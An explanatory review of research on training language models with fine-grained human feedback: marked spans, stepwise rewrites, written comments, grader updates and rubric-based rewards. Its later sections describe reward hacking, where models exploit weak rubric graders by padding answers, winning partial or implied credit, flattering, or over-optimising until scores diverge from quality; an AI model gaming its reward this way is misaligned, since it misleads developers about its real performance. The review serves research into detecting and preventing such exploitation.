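In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored passages in a model's answers. They first fine-tuned T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 example answers to factual questions. The model then answered about 2,850 more questions using excerpts from Wikipedia. Crowd workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the excerpts. They also noted when an answer was missing information.

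The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model scores every clause (they split sentences at commas and semicolons), giving +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does. The factual model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model gives one score at the end of the answer. During reinforcement learning, the scores are combined like this:

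reward at a token = Σₖ (wₖ × Rₖ) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Rₖ is the score from reward model k for the clause, sentence or answer that ends at that token, or 0 if none ends there. The weight wₖ sets how much that kind of error matters, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

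If a sentence without commas is relevant but false, its last token earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2 before the drift penalty. If the sentence were true, that token would earn 0.8. Ordinary preference training gives a single score at the end of the answer, so the algorithm has to infer from many answers which sentences raised or lowered the score.

A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests that the placement of the reward matters by itself. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores from an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single score for the whole text, while the other received a score after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. These changes add up to the change over the whole text, so both versions were trained on much the same information. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and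 to 0.081 with sentence scores.

### Marks against ordinary comparisons

To compare the marks with ordinary preferences, Wu and colleagues had the same workers judge four answers to each question in pairs. Marking passages and judging pairs each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, whereas writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

People then judged the two resulting models on 200 new questions. They preferred the model trained on marks in 61 cases (30.5%) and the model trained on comparisons in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. A lead that small could easily be due to chance.

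The evidence is stronger for particular errors. Workers found fewer false statements and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained on marks. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on comparisons also reduced false statements, but it increased irrelevance and repetition.

The comparison method may have done badly because its reward model was poor. That model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues think people find it easier to judge one specific kind of error than overall quality, which would make the marks easier to learn from. A developer with many more comparisons might have trained a better reward model, so the result applies mainly to small budgets.

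### What changing the weights did

Separate reward models let a developer change the balance between goals without collecting new feedback. Wu and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on relevance. The table shows the share of clauses and sentences that the reward models classified as error-free, and the average completeness score.

| Relevance weight | Length compared with first row | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
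|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

A lower relevance weight produced longer answers with more background. These answers scored higher on completeness, and also on factuality because the model copied more text from the passages. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they could rise without the answers improving. But the researchers also read 30 sets of answers and saw the same pattern in 24 of them.

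Removing a reward model altogether had stronger effects. Without the relevance reward model, answers became 76% longer, mostly because the language model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward model, the language model answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. If people mark only one kind of error, other kinds are therefore likely to increase.

### From a marked passage to a preference pair

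The reward models in this method make mistakes. The relevance model, for example, was right about only 69.6% of clauses. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used no reward models in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They had the language model rewrite the passages people disliked and used the rewrites to form preference pairs.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. In one example, the model had to infer from a review what the customer had expected of a plate of nachos. An annotator read the model's answer next to the source text and highlighted liked passages in green and disliked ones in red. After each highlight, a window opened with a list of reasons to tick, such as "It lacks depth or useful detail". The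 researchers based this list on comments from three people in a pilot study.

Suppose the annotator dislikes three passages in the nacho response. One says that the customer values variety, which the review doesn't support. Another mentions the toppings without explaining why they matter, and the third is a wordy transition. The software gives the model the question, the source, the marked response and the reasons, and tells it to fix one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The model writes out the whole response after each fix:

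- Version 0 is the original response.
- Version 1 no longer mentions variety.
- Version 2 also explains why the toppings matter.
- Version 3 also has a simpler transition.

Each version then counts as better than the one before, which gives three preference pairs. A full rewrite would give only one pair, with version 3 preferred to version 0. The model may edit text around a marked passage to keep the response coherent, but the software rejects a sequence if any step changes text in several separate places.

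Four annotators marked 277 responses in this way, averaging 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. This produced 1,303 rewrite steps. Nobody checked whether each step was an improvement, and CH-Wang and colleagues note that a half-edited response may be worse than the original because its style or purpose has become inconsistent.

### What the Elo scores show

The researchers trained several versions of the model and had people compare their answers to 40 new prompts. They summarised 263 such comparisons as Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Only differences between scores matter:

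P(model A beats model B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The table also gives scores from an automatic judge based on GPT-4, which made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The intervals show how far each model's human-judged score might differ from the best model's.

| Training | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the best | Elo, automatic judge |
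|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final versions only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First rewrite step only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise rewrites, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

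The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing 1,000 random samples from the prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. If an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with the two models being equally good.

Stepwise rewrites beat ordinary comparisons by 169 points, a 73% win rate. The interval barely excludes zero, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. The automatic judge's scores give a gap of 207 to 291 points, which makes the direction of the result fairly clear. Stepwise rewrites lead full rewrites by only 22 points, a 53% win rate. The interval for that lead extends well to either side of zero, so there is no good evidence that the intermediate steps help.

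The comparison with ordinary preferences wasn't perfectly even, because every preference-trained model except the one trained on comparisons had first been fine-tuned on the final versions. This probably matters little, since that fine-tuning alone had no visible effect.

A more serious problem is that the researchers never had the model rewrite its responses without human marks, so a second attempt alone might have improved them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this kind of control but didn't train on the results. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with or without feedback. A model about the same size as CH-Wang and colleagues' fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. Marks therefore probably help a small model rewrite, but some of the gain in Elo may come from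 rewriting alone.

Anyone who runs the missing control should use human judges, because an automatic judge can fail to prefer the corrected text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases with planted errors that only the revision with feedback had fixed. An automatic judge preferred the corrected revision 80.9% of the time when the smaller model had written the revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when a larger model had written them.

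### Why the marking seemed almost free

Annotating a pair of responses took 455 seconds with the full procedure, 9% longer than the 419 seconds it took when people only chose the better response. Annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons, which seems like too much to do in 36 extra seconds unless marking replaced some of the work of choosing. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that writing down faults adds little time because people have to read both long responses carefully and think about their faults in either case. This might not be true of short answers that people can compare at a glance.

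The researchers also calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per preference pair. A comparison gives one pair, while the full procedure gives an average of 10.4, one from the comparison and 9.4 from rewrite steps. They warn against relying on this figure, and in their own results, using all 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 raised the Elo score by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. Pairs from the same response share most of their text, and often the same annotator's tastes, so each new pair adds less information than a comparison of two new responses.

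With 9% more human time, the developer got a model that people preferred to the one trained on comparisons. Annotators may not need to mark everything, since one rewrite step per response did about as well as all of them in the reduced sample. However, the researchers took that sample from fully annotated responses, so they haven't tested whether people who mark only their one or two strongest objections would save time or produce equally good data.

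### Do people mark the same passages?

All four annotators marked the same 100 items so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement was moderate on which response was better (κ = 0.47) but negligible on the exact passages and reasons.

CH-Wang and colleagues treat differences in what people marked as information about the range of human preferences rather than as a failure. They hadn't asked anyone to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still accept each other's marks.

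A less favourable reading is that many marks were arbitrary. Someone who feels obliged to highlight something may pick one of a dozen mediocre sentences, and the model may improve just by rewriting the text, whichever sentences are marked. This is hard to rule out because there was no control without marks. The researchers also could have tested their explanation directly by showing annotators each other's marks, but they did not.

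In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in translations. When they worked independently, their marks overlapped only modestly, with an F1 of 0.31 to 0.35. But when they reviewed another translator's marks, they kept 62% to 67% unchanged and deleted only 21% to 25%. They also added more than half as many new marks as they had been given, so much of the disagreement came from errors that one person had missed.

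This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' reading, but some approval of other people's marks is politeness or inattention. Riley and colleagues also inserted fake marks at random places, and the translators left 13% to 25% of them unchanged. A few people were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Translation errors are also more objective than reasons for disliking an answer about nachos, so people might endorse each other's marks less often on such answers.

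Some evidence supports treating differences between people as information. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations. The annotators clearly had stable habits, but consistent feedback can still be misleading, for example if someone always marks wordiness and always overlooks false claims.

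Agreement also depends on how one measures it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), expert writers' agreement on problematic passages was 0.57 on a measure of overlap, but it fell to 0.23 when a match also required them to name the same kind of problem. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on where an error began and ended. But two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause contained irrelevant or repetitive text, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on clauses and sentences instead of exact highlights.

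Before training, a developer can check whether people agree on which sentences are bad. If they do, exactly where each marked passage starts and ends hardly matters. If they don't, a second person can review the marks, and the developer can mix in a few fake ones to identify reviewers who approve everything.

### When training on small edits collapses

When CH-Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO with stepwise rewrites, the model sometimes broke down completely. A likely cause is that the DPO loss depends only on how much more probable the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one. Suppose both start with a probability of 10 in a billion. If the preferred response falls to 5 in a billion and the rejected one to 1, their ratio rises from 1 to 5 and the loss goes down. But the model is now less likely to write either response, and the lost probability has gone to other text,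 which may be nonsense.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Two versions that differ in one passage seem especially prone to it, because it is hard to lower the probability of one without affecting the other. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the number of edited words is generally a poor predictor of the problem, and that the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses is a better one. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem just by setting a minimum length for edits, and should check whether the preferred responses become less probable during training.

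CH-Wang and colleagues tried four training losses, including some designed for very similar responses, and chose between them using separate validation data. A variant called APO-down did best for every kind of rewrite, while ordinary DPO did best for comparisons. The researchers consider how best to train on revisions an open question. A rewrite probably improves a response, but nobody knows by how much, and standard preference methods don't account for that uncertainty.

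They also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and don't know whether the method would improve the strongest current models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Feedback raised the share of planted errors fixed by 35 percentage points for their small model but by only 9 for the larger one, which found most of the errors without feedback. Human marks may therefore be most useful for faults that a strong model can't detect, such as an answer that misses what the user wanted.

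### Correcting the first mistake

In both methods, people mark a fault and leave the correction to training or to the model. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the annotator make a small correction immediately. The annotator finds the first wrong token and replaces it, either by choosing from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or by typing a new one. The software deletes everything after that token, and the model continues from the corrected text. This often keeps the model from repeating the mistake later in the response. Each correction also produces a preference pair whose two responses are identical up to the corrected token.

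Three annotators tried the tool on 21 image descriptions. Their median time was 330 seconds per prompt, compared with 681 seconds for editing the finished response by hand. Ranking four responses took 336 seconds, but in almost half the cases none of the four was good enough to train on. StepFun, the Chinese AI company that built the tool, has used it in over 130,000 sessions, and the model wrote 97% of the tokens in the accepted responses.

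The narrower question also seems to produce more agreement. Two annotators chose the same token for the first correction in 31% of cases, compared with 0.2% expected by chance, and came within four tokens of each other in 44%. Yang and colleagues have shown that people can collect corrections quickly with the tool, but they haven't yet trained a model on the individual corrections, so they haven't shown that the corrections improve training.

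### Using reactions instead of marks

For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team ran the largest experiment of this kind, using conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model read each engineer's reply and inferred whether the previous round of work had gone well, so the engineers did not have to mark anything. A reply such as "No, revert it" counts as negative. Most of the more than 500,000 labelled rounds were neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

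The researchers treated each round as a passage. Their training method, a form of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), doesn't need paired examples. It raises the probability of positive rounds and lowers that of negative ones, relative to the starting model, and trains on neutral rounds in the ordinary way. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. On an internal test, the success rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

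Both models learned from the same conversations, so the gain must come from how the training used the reactions. Leaving out the negative rounds lowered the average score on three software tests from 41.8% to 37.2%. A round that annoyed an engineer can still contain a lot of useful code. This is a reason to keep criticised responses and train against the fault, although the evidence here is about whole rounds, which are a much coarser unit than a marked sentence.

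Language models could also do the marking. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a shift from human marks to ones that a model generates or infers from verdicts on whole answers. Yang and colleagues tested how well models can find the first fault in responses that people had already corrected, most of them in Chinese and about images. GPT-6 picked the same place as the annotator in 24.5% of the faulty responses, which isn't far below the agreement between two people on a different set of prompts. But it accepted only 17.4% of the responses that people had approved, and tried to correct the rest. GPT-5.5 accepted the most, at 53.4%. A developer who let either model do the marking would be training on many corrections that no person had wanted.

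## Training on written comments and grading rules

A marked passage shows where an answer fails, and a written comment can also explain what is wrong or missing. Training needs a target text or a number, so developers have to convert the comment into one of these. Some have a model revise the answer based on the comment, then train on the revision. Others use comments to improve a grader, a language model that scores answers during training. Developers can also give the grader a rubric, a written list of criteria, to apply an expert's standards to answers the expert never reads.

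### Comment, revise, fine-tune

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, developed the older method using summaries of Reddit posts. An InstructGPT model with 175 billion parameters summarised 100 posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. The model then used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary. Software kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment, since a comment often describes what the better text should contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

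On 100 new posts, people preferred the resulting summary to the post author's own 51% of the time. Fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 44%. With so few posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so it was unclear how much the comments helped.

In a larger experiment, described in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to comment on the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries. A model fine-tuned using 100 of these comments did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. The researchers suspect that the comments were the reason. They had written the comments for the earlier experiment themselves, often spelling out what the summary should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied. With the annotators' comments, choosing the revision closest to the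 comment worked no better than choosing at random, so the researchers had a model judge whether each of five revisions followed the comment and kept the one with the highest probability of a "yes".

The recipe did better with all 5,000 comments. The table shows how often people preferred each method's summaries to summaries written by the annotators, which were much better than the Reddit authors' own.

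| Method | Preferred to annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the original summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned on revisions, best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

The standard errors are just under two points, so training on revisions was at best slightly better than training on the annotators' own summaries. The large gain came from a reward model, which the researchers trained on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used to pick the best of 64 attempts. This selection beat all the fine-tuned models even without the comments, but combining it with the comments worked best.

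Scheurer and colleagues also had the model revise its summaries without any comment, a control that CH-Wang and colleagues left out of their study of marked passages. People preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions that used the comment and 69.1% when a model also picked the best of five. Much of the improvement therefore came from having a second attempt. The comments did affect the content, since revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint in 49.6% of cases with the comment and 30.8% without it.

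People preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the revision the model chose. They evidently liked longer summaries, so their approval doesn't prove that a revision followed the comment.

At the time, only the largest models could use comments. Asked to delete up to three named words from a sentence, models with 175 billion parameters did so exactly in 36% to 39% of cases, and smaller ones in less than 9%. Size is less of an obstacle now, since CH-Wang and colleagues' rewriting model had only 8 billion parameters. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* extends the method to computer programs.

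The recipe discards the comment once the revision exists. Tayal and colleagues describe later methods that keep the comment in the training example, so that the model also learns how to respond to comments. But the model may learn to follow wrong comments as readily as right ones.

In all these versions, a comment improves only one training example. If the same comment teaches a grader what to look for, it can affect the score of every answer the model writes afterwards.

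### Updating the grader as the model changes

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use ordinary reinforcement learning with a grader in place of a reward model. Training makes the answers that beat the average for their prompt more likely. The grader is a language model about as capable as the one in training, so it is cheap to run but easy to fool, and over-optimisation sets in within a few hundred steps. The method uses an expert's comments to correct the grader before this goes too far:

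1. Train the model against the grader.
2. Have the expert score a sample of the new answers, and stop if the scores have dropped.
3. Collect the expert's comments on fresh answers.
4. Use the comments to update the grader.
5. Continue training with the updated grader.

Some versions skip the check in step 2 and update the grader after a fixed number of steps.

Ye and Benton tried the method on two tasks for which no program can check the answer. Claude Opus, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, was used in place of a human expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each answer and scored it out of 100.

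| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training, also used as grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |
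| Share of that gain with the original grader | 8% | 39% |

The direct training in the fourth row used around 100,000 answers graded by the expert, far more than people could provide. It defines the possible gain, and the researchers measure every other method by the share it recovers:

share recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (score after direct training − score before)

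The original grader's 8% on stories therefore corresponds to about three points, and its 39% on research plans to about seven. Even these gains depended on the expert, because the researchers used it to score the model every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the scores fell. The 100% mark is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers chose by hand when to stop the direct training. With further training, the model's outputs collapsed into a narrow range.

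Using the comments to improve the model's instructions, without changing its parameters, recovered nothing on stories and 25% on research plans.

### Rubrics, examples and fine-tuning compared

The easiest way to update the grader is to change its instructions. Ye and Benton gave Opus ten answers, along with the expert's and the grader's written assessments of each, and had it write a rubric for the grader. They repeated this 20 times for stories and 10 times for research plans. To choose between the rubrics, they measured how well the grader's scores tracked the expert's on 800 to 960 answers, then averaged the grader's scores under the best three. They trained for 50 steps at a time and had the expert score 100 new answers after each stretch. If the expert's scores had fallen by more than one standard deviation, they wrote new rubrics. Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics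 and checking for over-optimisation, since writing a rubric took only ten graded answers.

They also tried putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the instructions and fine-tuning the grader on thousands of such examples. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each method recovered and the number of answers the expert graded.

| Update to the grader | Short stories | Research plans |
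|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | Up to 35%, about 3,000 answers | About 35%, a thirtieth of the answers used in direct training |
| Separate examples for each prompt | About 35%, about 5,000 answers | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning, smallest version | About 80%, 3,000 answers, then 1,500 per update | 100%, 3,000 answers, then 1,500 per update |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 100%, 20,000 answers, then 10,000 per update | 100%, 6,000 answers, then 3,000 per update |

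Over a whole run, fine-tuning recovered 80% on stories with as few as one-twentieth as many graded answers as direct training, and 100% with one-third as many. On research plans, it recovered 100% with one-tenth as many.

Rubrics helped much less. On research plans they recovered slightly less than the original grader, so the expert's work on the rubrics brought no improvement. On stories, only the first update raised the expert's scores. Ye and Benton think that a grader's judgement is hard to repair by changing its instructions once a model has trained against that grader. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so the regular checks matter. Using the same five examples for every prompt worked worse than a rubric because the model learned to exploit the grader sooner.

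Asking the expert about the most difficult answers produced no better instructions than asking about answers picked at random. The researchers tried picking answers on which the grader's own scores varied most, and answers on which its scores differed most from the expert's.

Fine-tuning a story grader on a small number of examples at first made it agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data. A developer with a few dozen comments is probably better off writing a rubric.

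Updating the grader also seems to matter. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned graders from successive rounds and trained a new story model from scratch against each. The first grader, which had seen only stories from before training, did not recover the full gain, but the graders from the second and third rounds did. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later ones stayed accurate for longer. The later graders had also seen more examples in total, so fresh comments may not explain the whole difference.

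### Comments without scores, and scores without comments

One version of fine-tuning used only the expert's comments. The grader read a story with the expert's comment, then wrote its own assessment and score. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the comment and trained the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the possible gain, the same as when the grader also saw the expert's score and the reasoning behind it.

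A likely explanation is that a detailed comment already implies a rough score. If the expert complains about a confused plot and a clichéd ending, a grader that reads the comment will mark the story down. Training needs only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so the exact score hardly matters. It is also unreliable, since Opus's scores for the same story varied by four or five points.

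This is encouraging for human experts, who may find it easier to explain a fault than to score it consistently. However, Opus wrote long critiques with specific examples, and a person's two-line remark would give the grader less information. Ye and Benton tested this version only on stories.

They also trained a grader on scores alone, using as many graded stories as the largest version of fine-tuning. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert on current stories, but over-optimisation set in within 200 steps and the agreement soon collapsed again.

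A score, like a preference pair, doesn't show which quality of the response led to it, so the grader can learn to reward something incidental, such as elaborate vocabulary. Comments reduce this problem by identifying the qualities that matter.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the graders that learned from comments wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader produced a number directly. Skipping the assessment may explain some of its weakness. A better control would write its own assessment but learn only from the expert's scores.

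Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes produced considerably different results. The gap between fine-tuning and rubrics is too large to be explained by this variation, but smaller differences may be due to chance. Comments from different human experts would also be less consistent than comments from Opus, and writing even 3,000 detailed comments would take the experts a long time.

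### How a rubric becomes a reward

Ye and Benton used the same rubrics for every answer to a task. Many developers instead write a separate rubric for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these prompt-specific rubrics from fixed principles, such as honesty, that apply to all prompts.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A grader decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is:

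reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose the question is how to stop a nosebleed, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Says when to get medical help | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests how to prevent another nosebleed | 0.3 | Met | Met |
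| Avoids advising the person to tilt their head back | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76, and answer B scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 2.9 = 0.69. If these are the only two answers to the prompt, training makes A more likely and B less likely, although both meet the same number of criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also let the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to set well. But the weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer got its score, which helps developers correct the rubric.

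### What training on rubrics achieved

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and compared rubrics with a grader that simply rated each answer. Rubrics raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One generic list of criteria for all prompts worked less well because it missed what each question required.

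A second experiment used training questions from HealthBench itself and compared different sources for the rubrics.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

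A model could write rubrics about as well as people when it had a good reference answer to work from. Rubrics it wrote without one were hardly better than comparing the graded answer directly with a reference. Experts may therefore save time by writing or checking reference answers and leaving the rubrics to a model.

The HealthBench gain in the main experiments calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. A model that had learned to exploit this grader would also have scored well on the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence, since those questions have known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training with both answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone.

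### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether rising scores reflect better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grader's decisions.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three judges rejected. For example, if the grader newly accepts 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 13, the share is 65%. Requiring all three judges to agree makes this a cautious estimate.

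| Grader during training | Agreement with the judges (medical / science) | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weaker grader, the model mostly learned to get credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score kept improving until the end of training. Larger, more capable versions of Qwen exploited the weaker grader about as much.

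The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to say that the person should pinch the soft part of the nose and see a doctor if the bleeding continues:

- In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as an answer that mentions pinching but not the doctor.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. The answer might say that long nosebleeds can be serious, and the grader would infer the advice to see a doctor.
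- In 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as pinching the bridge of the nose.

Splitting a criterion that contains an "and" should prevent many errors of the first kind. The other two kinds are harder to prevent, but stating exactly what the answer must say and giving an example of an answer that doesn't meet the criterion probably helps. Both graders made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

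A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before and after training with the stronger grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. None of the criteria had a negative weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that rewarded including something. If an answer gains points for every expected fact and loses none for a false one, the easiest way to score well is to write a long answer full of claims. Criteria that deduct points for false or irrelevant statements might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

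Other exploits depend less on individual criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding, and introduces a testbed in which researchers bias the grader to check whether detection methods identify the exploit.

During an ordinary training run, a developer can regularly have a stronger model grade the same answers as the training grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends watching whether the gap between the two graders' scores grows, rather than how large it is. A constant ten-point gap doesn't indicate a problem, but a gap that grows from ten points to twenty does.

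Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers would be without the rubric:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same answers unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' scores peaked. The weak grader's own scores kept rising until the end of training, so they didn't show when the judges' scores had peaked. A developer could therefore end training when the gap stops moving towards zero, though so far the evidence comes from one family of models.

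### Extracting a rubric from old comments

Experts often can't list their criteria when asked, but they may have left hundreds of comments on earlier drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) infers a rubric from such comments. A language model reads the comments and writes a first version of the rubric. For each criterion, the model describes when it applies, what to say, how to distinguish it from similar criteria, and which comments illustrate it.

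The model then uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about each passage, and names the criteria it used. A second call to the model compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any mismatch. A third call revises the rubric, for example by splitting a criterion that is too broad or adding one that is missing. The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best on held-out comments.

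In one case, the comments came from a single reviewer of students' research proposals. The first rubric had five criteria, including missing citations and "marketing language" such as "groundbreaking". The final version had nine. It added complaints about literature reviews that only list papers, and also covered what the reviewer praised.

Yoshida and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 10 by how well they matched the expert's concern. They used two collections of real comments and seven collections of comments that a language model wrote from an existing rubric. The table shows average scores on new texts.

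| Comments | No rubric | Three similar past comments | First rubric | Final rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real) | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Student essays (real) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Seven other tasks (model-written) | 2.16 | 3.48 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| All nine tasks | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the overall gain comes from the model-written comments, which are an easier test because they came from a rubric that the method could recover. On real comments the improvement was small, and for the research proposals it was within the variation between runs. The rubric for these came from 118 comments on only seven proposals, so a larger archive might give better results. The first version brought most of the benefit, so a developer could reasonably start without the ten rounds of refinement.

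The predictions were about passages that the expert had already selected, so a rubric could score well and still be poor at finding faults in an unmarked text. Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help a model revise. They started with deliberately weak texts from six of the seven constructed tasks and counted how many more of the original criteria each text met after three revisions. The average increase was 3.41 criteria without a rubric, 4.03 with the first version of the rubric and 4.30 with the final one.

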